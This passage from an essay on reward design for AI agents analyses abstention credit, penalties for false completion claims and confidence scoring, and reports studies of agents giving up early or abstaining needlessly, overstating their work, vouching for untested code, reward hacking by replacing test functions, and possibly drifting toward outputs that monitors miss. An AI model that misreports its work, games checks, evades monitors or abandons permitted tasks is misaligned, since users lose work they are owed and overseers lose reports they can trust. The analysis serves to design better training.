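| Llama 3.1-8B | Yes | 52.2%, 47.7% | 44.4%, 18.8% |

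The two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention. Under the three-valued reward, the models abstained on 37% to 69% of questions. They gave fewer right answers, but the drop in wrong answers was much larger. For instance, when Llama answered without documents, its rate of wrong answers was 42.8 percentage points lower and its rate of right answers was 5.7 points lower.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Abstaining scored 0, and each run used a different penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle, a result that bears on how training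 responds to payoffs.

The effect was smaller on competition mathematics with a larger model. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34.39% of the problems. Raising it only to 1 cut wrong answers almost in half, to 6.25%, while right answers fell by about one percentage point, to 87.6%. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on penalties that varied by problem and were stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. An open rubric in the prompt therefore had a weak effect even when the model was trained with it.

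In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the credit for abstaining. They trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options and added "I don't know" as a fifth. Answering earns more than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold in the table.

| Credit for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen 4B: right, wrong, abstained |
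|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7.0% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0%, 6.0%, 78.0% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41.0% |

The results follow the rewards fairly closely. At a credit of −0.5, even guessing at random among the four options scores as well as abstaining, and neither model abstained. The models' accuracy also fits the difference between them at 0.3. Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering everything would score about −0.06 per question, well below the credit. Qwen got 67.5% right and would score 0.35, slightly above it. Granite could have scored higher by answering only the questions it was sure of, but it abstained on all of them. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points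 mean little, but the small sample doesn't explain a jump from 7% to 78%.

On mathematics problems, the same credit had opposite results depending on how often the model abstained before reinforcement learning. Granite initially said "I don't know" on 0.03% of the problems. After training with a credit of −0.25 for abstaining, it never did so and got 66% right. In another run, the team first taught Granite to abstain on questions it had got wrong, then trained it with the same credit. That model abstained on 81.2% of the problems and got 8.6% right. The average reward per problem was 0.32 in the first run and −0.22 in the second. In the first run, the model abstained too rarely for training to reinforce abstaining. In the second, it abstained too often, and training apparently never corrected this.

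### Reports on an agent's work

All of these experiments measure abstention, not checking. A model can learn to abstain on questions that look hard without testing any answer. None of them tests whether an agent that gets credit for honest reports also learns to look for faults in its work, though it would be reasonable to expect this.

An agent can also report more than "I don't know". After changing the database, it can write that the table, the entry form and the customer list work, but that the invoice page crashes for customers without a phone number. The developer then knows where to start. If the designer gives every report of incomplete work the same credit, this detailed report earns no more than "I could not finish".

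A designer could instead score the report part by part. Suppose each of the four parts earns 0.25 if it works and the agent reports it as done, 0.1 if it doesn't work and the agent reports it as unfinished, and 0 otherwise. The report above then earns 0.85. Claiming that everything works would earn 0.75, repairing the page would earn 1, and leaving all four parts undone and admitting it would earn 0.4. The agent earns more for each part it finishes and for being honest about the rest. However, finding and reporting a fault in one part now adds only 0.1. If the part works 70% of the time and a check finds 80% of its faults, checking adds 0.024 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the check itself lowers the reward by less than that.

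### Giving up early

Credit for reporting failure may teach an agent to stop trying. In the benchmark of Zeng and colleagues, some agents already named what was missing and stopped with time to spare, although such reports earned no credit. Credit would have rewarded them for stopping early. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that future work should penalize unnecessary abstention.

How strong this temptation is depends on whether the agent can tell if it has succeeded. Suppose an agent is stuck, and another hour of work would give it a 20% chance of finishing but lower its reward by 0.05. If it stops now, it earns A. If it carries on and can tell afterwards whether it succeeded, it can still report a failure and earn A, so the hour is worthwhile when

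0.2·(1 − A) > 0.05

which holds for any credit below 0.75. If it cannot tell, it has to choose blindly between claiming and reporting, and the hour is worthwhile only if 0.2 − 0.05 is above A, so for credits below 0.15. An agent with a reliable check can therefore receive a much larger credit before it gives up early.

In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model can stop at any point in its reasoning by choosing a special action that ends the attempt for a fixed reward. The designer adjusts this reward to control how often the model abstains. Stopping early can save computation on a hopeless attempt, but a high reward can also lead the model to abandon a promising one.

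One remedy is to keep the credit below the agent's current success rate, so that attempting a task and claiming completion earns more than giving up. But the success rate varies by task. A credit of 0.3 is safe on tasks the agent completes half the time. On tasks it completes one time in ten, giving up without checking earns more than an unchecked attempt, and the agent needs the most practice on these tasks.

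Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make the credit for abstaining depend on the question. For each group of responses in GRPO, their method calculates p, the share of attempted answers that were right, and adds 1 − 2p to the score of each abstention. Abstaining therefore loses 1 if every attempt was right and gains 1 if every attempt was wrong. They first put this adjustment into the reward itself, but that shifted the group's average and weakened the reinforcement of right answers on hard questions, and accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ordinary three-valued reward. They therefore apply the adjustment only after GRPO has compared the rewards, which leaves the scores of right and wrong answers unchanged.

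This adjustment discourages giving up on questions the model usually gets right, but encourages it on hard ones. Suppose a group of eight contains one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Under the three-valued reward, GRPO gives the right answer a score of about 2.1 and each abstention about 0.7. The adjustment raises each abstention to about 1.4, so the two abstentions together receive more reinforcement than the only right answer. If an agent's hard tasks worked this way, the method could teach the agent to give up on them just as it was starting to succeed.

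The measured benefit is also small. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions and tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions, many of which a model should decline because they are unanswerable or unclear. Compared with the three-valued reward, their method improved a combined measure of missed and needless abstentions on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to what chance would produce. Average accuracy was 72.6% with their method and 72.7% with the three-valued reward. Each result comes from a single training run.

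Another remedy is to give credit only when the grader confirms the reported fault. If the agent reports that the invoice page crashes, the grader opens the page to see whether it does. The agent whose work is right 70% of the time would then earn at most 0.3·A by reporting a failure without checking its work, because the work has a fault in only 30% of cases. Checking still earns 0.65 + 0.24·A, so it is worthwhile for every credit from about 0.21 up to 1, and the upper limit of 0.86 disappears. Reporting a failure without checking would earn even less if the agent had to name the right page.

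But confirming that a reported gap exists doesn't stop an agent from creating it. The agent can leave the invoice page untouched, truthfully report that the page doesn't work yet, and collect the credit. A designer probably needs both confirmation, to prevent false reports of failure, and a credit that is low or rises with each finished part, to give the agent a reason to do the work.

The grader could instead confirm that the task is beyond the agent. Wei and colleagues tried a version of this for questions, sampling 256 answers to each training question and marking it as outside the model's knowledge if none was right. On those questions, abstaining earned +1 and any other response earned −1. This prevents the model from earning credit for abstaining on questions it can answer, but it may penalize a right answer that the model learns to give later. Running an agent 256 times on every long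 task would also take a lot of compute.

### Training on impossible tasks

The designer doesn't need to measure the agent's ability if the task is impossible by construction. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, from August 2025, describes giving the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for honestly admitting this. Some were coding tasks that were far too large, or that needed a network connection or hardware that was missing. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool such as web browsing, or removed something that the request depended on, such as an image.

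Such training can reward an agent for checking whether a task is possible. Suppose one task in five is impossible, and reporting a task as impossible earns 1 if that is true and 0 otherwise. A quick test of the network and the files that identifies 90% of the impossible tasks, with no false alarms, would raise the average reward by 0.18, minus any reward lost by running the test. However, an agent could learn to detect obstacles such as a missing connection and still never open the invoice page to look for bugs in its own finished code.

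OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, o3:

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks | 17% | 47% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 11% | 61% |
| Deceptive responses, missing image | 9% | 87% |
| Abstained when it should have, AbstentionBench | 53% | 44% |

The improvement was largest on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. It was 9 points on AbstentionBench, which resembles them less. The two models differ in many ways besides the reward, so the comparison cannot isolate the reward's effect. The tests also do not measure how often the model gives up on a task it could have finished.

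Outside these tests, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning for signs of deception in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. OpenAI estimates that 81% of the monitor's flags are correct and that it catches 84% of deceptive responses.

In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI continues to track deceptive behaviour on typical user requests, mainly to detect whether a new model has become worse. The tracked behaviours now include asking the user for unnecessary confirmation, which OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. This resembles a mild form of giving up early, since the agent hands a decision back to the user when it could have carried on.

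## Penalties for false claims of completion

A designer can also widen the gap in reward between an honest report and a false one by penalizing an agent for claiming to have finished a job that it has not. The penalty affects training only if agents make such claims fairly often. Researchers have found many of them, although the rates depend on what they counted in each study.

### How often agents overstate their work

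In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 such claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. The others misdescribed a result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

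The largest group of overstatements consisted of 110 claims that something was complete when a required part was missing. Another 71 were promises about behaviour under conditions that the code didn't handle, and 56 were claims that the whole thing worked, based only on an edit or a narrow test. In one case, the agent tested a plugin's startup only with a stand-in for the real program. The plugin passed, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

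The 69.3% is a share of admitted misreports, so it doesn't measure how common misreports are. To measure that, the team drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. These unfaithful claims include wrong counts and unfounded explanations, so the share of reports with a false completion claim is probably lower.

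In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had five models build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, and compared their final reports with the records of each run. On tasks that began with an empty workspace, 42 of 50 runs ended with a report, and the records contradicted 6 of these. On tasks that involved raising a working agent's score, 19 of 25 runs ended with a report, and the records contradicted 3. All nine contradicted reports were among the 40 that claimed completion. The other 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure.

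This count is narrow because failing hidden cases was not enough for a report to count as contradicted. Only three of the 50 runs that began with an empty workspace scored above 50 out of 100 on those cases, so at least 20 of the 23 completion claims on these tasks came from runs that scored 50 or less.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with outcomes directly. Agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot in tasks such as stacking bowls or hanging up a mug. An agent could end its attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden verifier checked the result without showing the agent the verdict. The table covers only failed attempts.

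| Model and scaffold | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, shared scaffold | 38 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| All nine configurations | 491 | 74 | 72 | 345 |

Most failed attempts ended without a claim, usually because the agent reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time. When an agent made a claim about a failed attempt, it claimed success about half the time. Across all attempts, agents claimed success 247 times, and 30% of those claims were false. They reported failure 74 times and were wrong only twice.

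None of these studies shows why agents overstate their work, because the researchers examined finished models and did not vary the training rewards. The agents may have learned that claiming success raises their reward, or they may have misjudged their work. Yang, He and colleagues cite two systems in which describing the work favourably did seem to raise the reward. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the results of an agent's commands, learned to add assurances of success to its simulated outputs, which raised its scores from a judge but not its accuracy. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON added statements that its answers were helpful or perfect. Training can therefore reinforce claims of success if the grader gives higher scores for them, but neither case involves a coding agent's report on its own work.

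### How large the penalty must be

Let L be the amount that the designer deducts for a false completion claim. Take again the agent that is right 70% of the time, finds 80% of its faults and loses 0.05 by checking, with no false alarms. Suppose that it cannot repair any fault (ρ = 0) and that an honest report of incomplete work earns 0. If the grader catches every fault, the same three policies as before earn:

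- q − (1 − q)·L, or 0.7 − 0.3·L, for claiming completion without checking.
- 0 for reporting failure without checking.
- q − (1 − q)·(1 − d)·L − c, or 0.65 − 0.06·L, for checking first.

The agent that checks still incurs some penalties, because its check misses a fault in 6 of every 100 rollouts. But it avoids the penalty in the 24 rollouts where the check finds one. Checking therefore earns more than an unchecked claim if 0.24·L is above 0.05, so L must be above about 0.21. It earns more than an unchecked report of failure if 0.65 is above 0.06·L, so L must be below about 10.8. In general, checking pays when

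c/((1 − q)·d) < L < (q − c)/((1 − q)·(1 − d))

Now suppose that the grader misses 60% of faults, including the ones that the check would find. A claim of completion for faulty work then earns 1 in 60% of cases and loses L in the other 40%, so

w = 0.6 − 0.4·L

An agent that finds a fault can report it and earn 0 instead of w. Checking beats an unchecked claim when

0.24·(0.4·L − 0.6) > 0.05

which requires L to be above about 2.02, nearly ten times the earlier threshold. The penalty now falls on fewer than half of the false claims, and it also has to cancel the reward that the undetected ones earn. If L is below 1.5, even an agent that has found a fault does better to claim completion.

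The upper limit also rises, to about 28.6, because the grader misses most of the faults that the check didn't catch. For both limits, if x is the limit with an accurate grader, the limit with a grader whose miss rate is m is (x + m)/(1 − m).

| Penalty L | Claim unchecked | Report unchecked | Check first | Best policy | Best policy if the grader misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.670 | 0 | 0.644 | Claim | Claim |
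| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0 | 0.620 | Check | Claim |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.530 | Check | Claim, barely |
| 5 | −0.800 | 0 | 0.350 | Check | Check |
| 12 | −2.900 | 0 | −0.070 | Report | Check |
| 30 | −8.300 | 0 | −1.150 | Report | Report |

The lower limit of 0.21 equals the smallest credit for honest reports that made checking worthwhile for this agent, because both schemes widen the same gap between a false claim and an honest report. As in the shipping example, the upper limit depends on how reliable the check is. With a check that finds only 40% of faults, the agent gives up when the penalty exceeds about 3.6.

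The best policy depends on task difficulty, as it does with credit for honest reports. With a penalty of 1 and an accurate grader, checking is best on tasks where the agent's work is right about 21% to 94% of the time.

A grader that rejects correct work lowers the upper limit on the penalty much further, because it penalizes some true claims. If the grader catches every fault but wrongly rejects 10% of correct work, the agent that checks first earns 0.58 − 0.13·L. It gives up when the penalty exceeds about 4.5 instead of 10.8, although its work and its checking are as good as before.

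All of this assumes that the agent can report failure without losing L. Without that option, V is −0.05 for this agent whatever the penalty, but an agent that repairs one fault in ten still gains from checking if the grader is accurate and L is above about 1.08.

### Every false claim, or only the knowing ones

So far the penalty has applied to every false claim the grader catches, but a designer may prefer to penalize only claims the agent knew were false. Suppose the agent reports that the database job is done, but the invoice page crashes. Under the strict rule, the agent loses L whether or not it ever opened the page, while under the knowledge rule it loses L only if it had seen the crash.

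The next table gives the value of verification for the same agent when L is 3. It compares verifying with making an unchecked claim, or with reporting failure where that would earn more.

| Penalty | Accurate grader | Grader misses 60% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 3 for every false claim that the grader catches | +0.470 | +0.094 |
| 3 only if the agent also knew of the fault | −0.050 | −0.194 |

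With an accurate grader, the knowledge rule has no effect on whether checking is worthwhile. An agent that skips the check cannot know of a fault, so it can claim completion without risking the penalty. The rule does encourage honesty after a check, because an agent that has found a fault does better to report it than to lose L.

With a lenient grader, the knowledge rule gives an agent an incentive not to check its work. Without any penalty, an agent that finds a fault can still claim completion and earn 0.6 on average. The knowledge rule makes that claim too risky for an agent that has checked, but one that never opens the invoice page still earns that 0.6 average.

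Credit for honest reports can offset this. With an accurate grader, a credit above about 0.21 is enough to make checking worthwhile. With the lenient grader, the credit must fall in a narrow range, between about 0.81 and 0.90. Below that range checking isn't worthwhile, and above it the agent gets more reward by reporting every job as unfinished.

The main argument for the knowledge rule is that the strict rule punishes honest error. Even an agent that checks every job makes a false claim in 6 of every 100 rollouts. A penalty of 3 then lowers its average reward by 0.18, although it did what the designer wanted. This can seem unfair, and it can also distort training. GRPO usually scores whole rollouts, so when a careful agent misses a fault, the penalty also makes it slightly less likely to run tests in future. Over many rollouts, checking should still earn more reward, since an agent that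 never checks makes 30 false claims per 100. In a small group, however, rollouts without checks can easily score higher by chance.

A penalty for false claims may also stop the agent from reporting success when it has good reason to believe it succeeded. After a passed check, its work is right about 92% of the time. A developer would usually want to hear that the job is done, with a note of what the agent tested, but under a penalty of 12 the agent gets more reward on average by saying that it failed.

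One argument for penalizing honest mistakes as well as lies is that a training reward is an incentive and need not express blame. The user also loses as much from an honest mistake as from a lie. In 286 cases that Yang, He and colleagues traced after a user challenged a report, sorting out the problem took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. It also took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user in the 284 cases where the researchers could count them. Penalizing both is also easier, because the grader needs to establish only that the work is faulty and that the report claims otherwise.

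It is much harder to prove that an agent knew its claim was false. In four of the six contradicted *AgentSWE* reports on tasks that began with an empty workspace, the agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file differed from every version that it had run. Only two of the six reports conflicted with feedback or audits that the agent had already seen. In one of those two, a judge scored both practice cases 5 and reported no matching citations, and one round later Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated.

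Even this does not prove that the model knew. It may have misread the feedback or attended to something else. In a long rollout, the evidence may no longer be in the model's input. The shared scaffold in *CodeActionBench* includes images from only the two most recent rounds of observation, so an agent that saw a badly placed bowl earlier may no longer have that image when it writes its report. A designer could ask the agent separately what it knew, as confession training does, but a penalty that depends on the answer gives the agent a reason to deny knowing.

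A compromise is to penalize claims that go beyond what the record supports. Yang, He and colleagues distinguish claims that the record contradicts from claims that are broader or more certain than it justifies. A grader can often see the difference in the log. If the agent writes that it tested the invoice page and the log contains no such test, the grader doesn't need to know what the agent believed. An agent that tested the page carefully but missed a subtle fault would not be penalized.

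Under this rule, the designer must also set a suitable reward for the honest report "I made the change but didn't test it". If that report earns the full reward whenever the work is right, the agent can again skip the check without risking a penalty and earn 0.7 on average. Checking first earns 0.65, because a claim backed by a passed test isn't penalized even if it turns out to be false. To make checking the better choice, the reward for right but untested work must therefore be less than about 0.93. Like a bonus for checking, the rule also gives the agent a motive to run a test that checks nothing, just to have something to cite.

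### Penalties for actions that a program can verify

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalized agents during training for actions rather than claims. They wanted to stop agents from breaking rules that do not affect whether the task succeeds, such as a ban on calling customers outside business hours. A reward for the outcome cannot teach such rules, so a fixed program checks each action as it happens, deducting reward for forbidden actions and adding reward for required ones. The training program applies each deduction to the tokens of the offending action and scales these rewards separately from the outcome reward.

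They give four conditions for a penalty to work:

1. The penalty must target a concrete action that a program can verify. Penalizing a lack of progress teaches the agent to do nothing, since an agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones.
2. The reward for the outcome must remain the main reason to act. In their experiments, a penalty without that reward reduced task success to zero in every run, which they call the inaction trap.
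3. Each penalty needs a matching credit for doing the right thing.
4. The agent must be able to reach the right behaviour early in training, and the target must be hard to game. They added a few scripted demonstrations for the first purpose, and they warn that a learned judge of compliance can itself become the thing that the agent games.

On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, almost every episode was free of violations and task success stayed high. Two of the rules required the agent to verify a precondition before acting and to read something before changing it, so the result is some evidence that penalties can teach an agent to check first. However, the penalty did not produce this reliably without the matching credit and the demonstrations.

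Li and Shi also trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real shell, and penalized destructive commands such as deleting whole directories. Across five runs with each reward, agents averaged 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 without it. The penalized agents also took more productive actions, about 13 per episode compared with about 4, so they had not become passive. Both groups solved few tasks, 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without, a difference within the variation between runs. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test whether the benefit persists in a capable model that succeeds often.

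The experiment supports only limited conclusions about false claims. A program can recognize a command that deletes a directory before the command runs, but the truth of "the job is done" depends on the quality of the work, which the grader may misjudge. The rules in *RLVP* also applied whether or not the agent succeeded, whereas a penalty for false completion claims can only fall on work that failed.

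The four conditions still apply fairly well by analogy. Making a claim is an action, so the first condition favours penalizing claims that a program can check against the log, such as "all tests pass". An agent could avoid the penalty by reporting failure on every job, which is the equivalent of the inaction trap. Credit for honest reports serves as the matching reward, but the agent has to produce such reports in its rollouts before training can reinforce them.

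Penalising only the words of a false claim could be a drawback, because the update makes that claim less likely in similar situations but doesn't directly reinforce the test that would have prevented it. Deducting from the whole rollout's reward is less precise, but it also favours the test when checked and unchecked rollouts are compared in the same group.

### When the monitor makes mistakes

A designer who penalizes false claims needs a way to detect them. Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it found 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. With just a one-sentence instruction, the same model found 59.7%, and 78.8% of its flags were correct.

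In one of FaithDetector's false alarms, the agent had reported that installing a set of packages created a certain file. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file had been absent before and the installation had succeeded in that folder, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. In training, a penalty based on such flags would encourage the agent to confirm things it already had good reason to believe. The team tested the detector only on finished reports, so they don't know how well it would work once an agent trained against it.

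*Steering RL Training* shows how imperfect monitors affect training. It benchmarks ways to prevent reward hacking, which means earning the reward without solving the task as intended. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and left a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. Without intervention, the model learned to exploit this, and at the end of training it cheated in about 79% of its answers.

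The experimenters then used a monitor to flag cheating. They either deducted reward from the flagged answers or left those answers out of the update, a method they call screening. They ran each version three times. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating near zero, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

Less accurate monitors gave mixed results:

- When the experimenters randomly corrupted the perfect monitor's labels to make it 90% accurate, one of the three runs with a penalty learned to cheat, and the average rate of cheating was 15%.
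- At 70% accuracy, the penalty still suppressed cheating better than screening did, but the model learned less about programming.
- A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only about 80% accurate during training. The penalty based on it nevertheless reduced cheating to 0%.
- A judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 was about 50% accurate during training but caught roughly 85–95% of cheating. Its penalty gave some protection and clearly reduced coding performance.

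Overall, more accurate monitors were associated with better coding performance, but monitor accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with the rate of cheating. The experimenters think the model attributed some wrongly applied penalties to harmless parts of its code. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties, but more of the screening runs led to cheating.

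The run that failed at 90% accuracy illustrates the problem of setting L. Right code earned 3 and correct formatting 0.5, and the penalty was also 3. A cheating answer that the monitor caught therefore kept 0.5, while one that it missed earned 3.5, for an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so cheating earned more on average than failing honestly, even though the monitor caught nine cheats in ten. The experimenters calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.10. If the monitor also wrongly flags one honest answer in ten, honest failures lose reward too, and the penalty must exceed 3.75 to make cheating worse than failing honestly. If the monitor correctly classifies only 70% of cheating answers and 70% of honest ones, the penalty must exceed 7.5. The penalty has to be larger than the gain from cheating divided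 by the monitor's Youden's index, which is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. Raising the penalty also takes more reward from honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake.

However, this arithmetic predicts more cheating than occurred. A penalty of 3 was below the threshold at 70% accuracy too, yet it still suppressed most of the cheating. The untrained model cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers, so chance may have determined whether the monitor missed enough early attempts for training to reinforce them. Three runs per version are too few to tell whether it did.

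Training may also have made the monitors less accurate. In runs where cheating took hold, their accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first and last steps. In one run with the judge, the model's answers became much longer, and the judge was worse at spotting cheating in long answers. In a run with the probe, the model added more comments to its code, some of which did not describe what the code did. Both runs used screening, and two runs are too few to establish that the model had learned to evade the monitors.

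An agent penalized for false completion claims could similarly drift towards long or vague reports that a monitor finds hard to fault. This is a conjecture, since the benchmark penalized a small model, with its reasoning switched off, for cheating in short programs, and did not involve reading reports.

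## Scoring the report separately from the work

A penalty for false claims makes every completion claim risky, including an honest one that turns out to be mistaken. A designer can instead reward an accurate report however well or badly the work itself scores. An agent that finds the invoice crash then loses no reward by describing it, and can gain some even if it cannot repair the page. The report can be a number, such as the agent's confidence that its work is right, or a written account that a separate judge grades.

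### Paying for accurate confidence

Suppose the agent ends the database job by stating that it is 70% confident in its work. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the work is right and 0 if it is faulty. For a confidence of 70%, the gap is 0.09 if the work is right and 0.49 if it is faulty. If the work is right with probability q and the agent states a confidence of r, the average gap is

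q·(1 − r)² + (1 − q)·r² = q·(1 − q) + (r − q)²

This is smallest when r equals q, so the agent does best by stating its true chance of success. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Right work earns 1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence, while faulty work earns 0 at zero confidence and −1 at full confidence. An agent that states its true chance of success earns on average

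q − q·(1 − q) = q²

Since q² rises with q, the agent should also do the work as well as it can. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. The reward for right answers is needed because an agent rewarded only for calibration could leave the customer table untouched, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

The proof also requires a bounded penalty. The logarithmic score is proper too, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. If RLCR used that score, an agent less than about 65% sure of its answer would earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that Damani and colleagues tried rewards that can be exploited this way but did not show clear evidence of such exploitation on practical datasets.

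### What a check is worth under confidence scoring

An agent that cannot repair anything earns q² without a check. A perfect check tells it whether to state 100% or 0%, so it earns 1 for right work and 0 for faulty work, or q on average. The value of verification is therefore

V = q − q² − c = q·(1 − q) − c

With q at 0.7 and c at 0.05, V is +0.16. Under a pass-fail reward, it would be −0.05.

The check used in earlier examples finds only 80% of faults. The agent states a 0% chance that its work is correct after a failed check and about 92% after a passed one. The average gap across all rollouts is then 0.055, instead of 0.21 without the check, and V is about +0.105. If the agent could also repair half of the faults it found, V would be about +0.22, compared with +0.07 under a pass-fail reward.

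The table assumes that the agent cannot repair faults and knows how often its work is right.

| Chance that the work is right | V, pass-fail | V, confidence scoring, perfect check | V, confidence scoring, check finds 80% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.050 | +0.160 | +0.065 |
| 50% | −0.050 | +0.200 | +0.117 |
| 70% | −0.050 | +0.160 | +0.105 |
| 90% | −0.050 | +0.040 | +0.020 |
| 95% | −0.050 | −0.0025 | −0.012 |

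Checking increases the agent's reward most when the agent is unsure. Under Chow's rule for abstaining, a check affects the reward only if it moves the agent's confidence across a threshold, whereas the Brier score rewards any result that makes the stated confidence more accurate. But if the agent is rightly 95% sure, even perfect checks on 100 jobs would add only 4.75 to the total reward and incur a penalty of 5. The agent therefore gets more reward by skipping the checks, and the developer receives five faulty jobs labelled 95% certain.

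Overconfidence makes this worse. If the agent states 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a perfect check would raise its average reward by about 0.22. But the agent, trusting its stated confidence, would expect checking to bring a small loss and would skip it. Training may correct this, since updates depend on the rewards that rollouts actually earn. However, the agent can lower its confidence in the right places only if it can tell the jobs it gets wrong from those it gets right. An agent that has misread the request may have no sign of its mistake.

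### How much a score can pay for a check

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best choice, but *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) points out that it may still give too little reward for the work of finding out. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) calculates the most that a proper rule can reward information if every score lies between 0 and 1. For a perfect check, this maximum is the smaller of q and 1 − q. It is 0.3 when the agent is right 70% of the time (q = 0.7), compared with 0.21 for the Brier score. At 95% it is 0.05, exactly the amount deducted for the check in the example, so no proper rule within those bounds can make checking worthwhile for that agent.

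For the agent that is right 70% of the time, one version of the best rule gives a reward of about 0.43 for correctly reporting that the work is right, 1 for correctly reporting that it is faulty, and 0 for a mistaken report. The agent averages 0.3 with either report if it doesn't check, and 0.6 if it checks perfectly. To set these rewards, the designer has to know the agent's success rate, which varies by task and changes during training. The designer can use the Brier score without knowing that rate. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that quadratic rules, which include the Brier score, can be the best choice in some settings where the designer is uncertain what the agent can learn.

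A designer could also give the report more weight. Doubling the Brier term in RLCR would raise the value of a perfect check from −0.0025 to +0.045 for the agent that is right 95% of the time. But it would also discourage honest attempts at hard tasks, because an agent with less than a 50% chance of success would get more reward by deliberately submitting faulty work with 0% confidence.

An agent may also inflate a properly scored confidence report if the report decides what happens next. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses this problem. Suppose a system merges the database change automatically if the agent states at least 90% confidence. An agent that is 70% sure loses an average of 0.04 on the Brier score by stating 90%. If an automatic merge is worth more than that to the agent, it does better to exaggerate, and it has less reason to run a check that might stop the merge.

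### What models learn from confidence scoring

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. For RLCR, they prompted the model to give an answer, then analyze its uncertainty, then state its confidence. Calibration error in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of right answers, among answers with similar confidence.

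| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's confidence much more realistic with little or no loss of accuracy. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was low, but a model can achieve that without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Assigning 62% confidence to every answer would have given almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, so its ability to distinguish right from wrong answers improved the score by only about 0.025.

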